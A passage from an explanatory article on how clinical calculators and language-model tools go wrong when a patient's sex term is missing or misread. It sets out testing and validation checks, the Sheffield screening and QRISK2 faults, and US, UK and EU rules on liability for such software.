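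If the patient's sex is missing, the program can calculate the result for both sexes and continue if the dose is the same. The 72-year-old taking rivaroxaban in the earlier example had a Cockcroft–Gault clearance of 43 mL/min as a woman and 51 as a man. The label's cut-off of 50 lies between the two, so the program would have to ask for the patient's sex. With a creatinine of 0.8 mg/dL instead of 1.0, the clearances would be 54 and 64, and the dose would be 20 mg either way.

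Body size needs the same treatment. If a program assumes a BSA of 1.73 m² when height is missing, the conversion to mL/min leaves the value unchanged, and a large patient gets too little carboplatin.

#### Show the inputs and the version

A doctor can't check a result of "43 mL/min" without knowing the equation and inputs. A useful output for this patient would be: Cockcroft–Gault, actual weight; female, from "manages her own medicines", factor 0.85; 72 years; 54 kg; creatinine 1.0 mg/dL; 43 mL/min, not indexed. The quote from the note shows the doctor how the tool determined the patient's sex. A CKD-EPI result should also include the year of the equation.

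#### Swap the sex and compare

The laboratory in Sheffield found its fault by accident when it changed a woman's date of birth and the risk didn't move. A program can do this deliberately by applying the earlier paired test to every result, with the patient's sex swapped:

| Tool, changing a man to a woman | Correct change | Change if the sex term is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cockcroft–Gault, same weight | × 0.85 | None |
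| Cockcroft–Gault, ideal weight, height 160 cm | × 0.78 | × 0.92 if only the 0.85 is missing |
| CKD-EPI 2021, creatinine 0.9 mg/dL or more | × 0.75 | None |
| CKD-EPI 2021, creatinine 0.7 mg/dL | × 0.94 | None |
| MELD 3.0, before rounding | + 1.33 points | None |
| CHA2DS2-VASc | + 1 point | None |
| CHA2DS2-VA | None | None |

The expected change from switching sex depends on the equation and its inputs. A check that always looked for 0.85 would reject a correct Cockcroft–Gault result that used ideal weight. For CKD-EPI 2021, the check works best at a creatinine of 0.9 mg/dL or more, so the program should run it at a fixed value such as 1.2 as well as at the patient's own. It would then catch the error that Krohn-Grimberghe found in the benchmark's code, because using a κ of 0.7 for both men and women makes the change × 1.01 instead of × 0.75.

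Tools with separate equations for each sex, such as PREVENT, have no single expected ratio between male and female results, so a developer has to check their output against worked examples for men and women.

This check cannot detect when a model mistakes a woman for a man, because the ratio between the male and female results is correct whichever one the program reports. That error can be found only by comparing the sex used in the calculation with the note.

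#### Validate what the model extracts

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of checking the inputs. Before calculating, their system confirms that every value is present, has the right type and unit, and is one of the allowed answers. It then compares the values with the note again and sends any error back to the model to correct. Without these checks, accuracy fell from 59.5% to 53.4% on cases that needed several calculators. On 62 cases in which one calculator's result fed into another, as a kidney estimate does in a heart score, the number of correct answers fell from 47 to 40.

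Most of these checks would miss an incorrectly entered sex, because "male" is a permitted answer for any patient. The final comparison with the note might catch it. Zhao and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not test whether a model asks for information missing from the note.

#### Test every branch and watch the totals

Random test cases are a poor way to cover an equation with several branches. CKD-EPI 2021 needs at least six cases, covering a man and a woman who each have a creatinine below 0.7 mg/dL, between 0.7 and 0.9, and above 0.9. A pharmacist can work out the answers by hand in a few minutes. Some tests should also start from a stored patient record, because tests with typed inputs would have missed the QRISK2 fault. Testers then need to separate the results by sex, age group, race and body size.

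Monitoring a calculator's results can catch faults that testing misses. The Independent reports that about 4,000 women took the Sheffield test while the fault lasted, so the fault hid about four high-risk results in every 100. If a hospital expected four high-risk results in its first 100 tests, the probability of getting none by chance would be less than 2%. The nurses noticed such a shortage without any statistics. An automatic monthly count of high-risk results would have made their reports harder to dismiss.

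### United States law

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes almost every American hospital. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under Section 1557 on "patient care decision support tools" (45 CFR 92.210). The rule covers any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions, including chatbots, calculators in hospital records systems and paper charts.

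As issued, the rule gives hospitals and other covered providers two continuing duties from 1 May 2025. They must make reasonable efforts to identify the tools they use that take race, sex, age or another protected characteristic as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The rule doesn't ban such inputs. A hospital can keep the 0.85 factor for women in the Cockcroft–Gault equation, but it should know the factor is there and be able to justify it.

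The duty to identify tools covers only those that use a protected characteristic, so a program that is missing its sex term would not appear on the hospital's list. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply, but a patient or regulator would first have to notice the fault.

An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about policies that treat everyone alike but affect groups unequally. Accidentally omitting a sex term from an equation usually falls into this category. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the 2024 rule's extension of sex discrimination to gender identity, which weakens the rule for transgender patients whose results depend on which constants a laboratory uses. The ruling left in place the duties concerning race, age and sex itself.

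The FDA regulates some medical software as a device. In 2016 Congress exempted software that supports a health professional's decisions if the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify for the exemption. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026 and became more lenient toward software that gives a single recommendation. It also does not enforce device requirements for simple calculations that clinicians routinely use, such as body mass index.

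A calculator that displays its equation, inputs and sources has a good case for the exemption, while a language model that returns only a dose has a weaker one. But an exempt calculator can reach patients without the FDA having checked its constants.

### British and European law

In the UK, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, which is why the MHRA was involved in the QRISK2 case. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports that TPP disabled the calculator at the regulator's direction. One NHS safety standard applies to the maker (DCB0129) and another to the organisation that uses the software (DCB0160). The maker and the organisation must each appoint a clinical safety officer and keep a log of hazards, and "sex missing from the record" would be an obvious hazard to list. The Equality Act 2010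 also requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people of different sexes, races and ages.

NHS FASP's *FASP laboratory handbook*, since withdrawn, describes a national specification for Down's syndrome screening software, so that all laboratories calculate the risk in the same way. In 2000 the Sheffield hospital was the only one in Britain using its program for this screening, according to The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error*, so no other laboratory could have noticed the same fault.

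European Union law is stricter about calculators than American law. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that a program that uses a patient's data to detect unsuitable drugs and excessive doses is a medical device. Under the current regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an outside body's assessment before sale. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for some medical devices that contain AI, including checks for bias in their data, but these requirements do not apply before August 2027.

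A new EU directive on product liability covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so a person injured by a defective calculator can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. The claimant must still show that the software was defective and caused the harm, although courts can presume either in some technically complex cases.

### Who answers for an omitted term

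In a brief published by the California Health Care Foundation, the Digital Medicine Society finds that clinicians, software vendors, specialty societies and insurers each control part of the problem with race-based tools, and that health systems have no consistent inventory of them. The Society asks Californian health systems to list these tools and assess the clinical harm and legal exposure each creates. The same list would be a sensible place to record which tools need a sex, age or size term to be correct.

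Responsibility was clear in the Sheffield case. The hospital had written the software, tested it and issued the results, and the chief executive of the trust that ran it apologised to the families. Responsibility for QRISK2 was more divided. ClinRisk had developed the score, TPP had connected it to the records, and thousands of doctors had acted on the results. TPP told the press that SystmOne presented the calculator "as an advisory tool", according to Digital Health's *MHRA issues alert over QRisk2 calculator in TPP* (2016). Doctors still had to review patients, and TPP still had to discuss compensation with NHS England.

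If a hospital's AI tool omits the 0.85 factor for women, a woman who should take 15 mg of rivaroxaban could be prescribed 20 mg and have a serious bleed. The doctor who signed the prescription would remain responsible for it, and a court would probably ask whether a competent doctor would have noticed the error. Many would not, because the wrong creatinine clearance of 51 is plausible. The hospital chose the tool and would have to show that it had tested it on women. In many places the maker would be liable if the program was defective, but not if the hospital had changed the formula or how records fed into it.

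A doctor who pastes the note into a general chatbot has less protection. Device law depends largely on the purpose the maker intends, so it may not cover a chatbot that its maker does not offer for medical decisions. No hospital has tested the chatbot for this calculation either, so most of the responsibility falls on the doctor and perhaps the doctor's employer.

The outcome of any such dispute would depend on what records the hospital kept. If it stored the note, the values the model extracted, the program version and the output, an investigator can tell whether the patient's sex was missing from the note, misread by the model or absent from the formula. If it kept only the final number, it may be impossible to establish who made the mistake.
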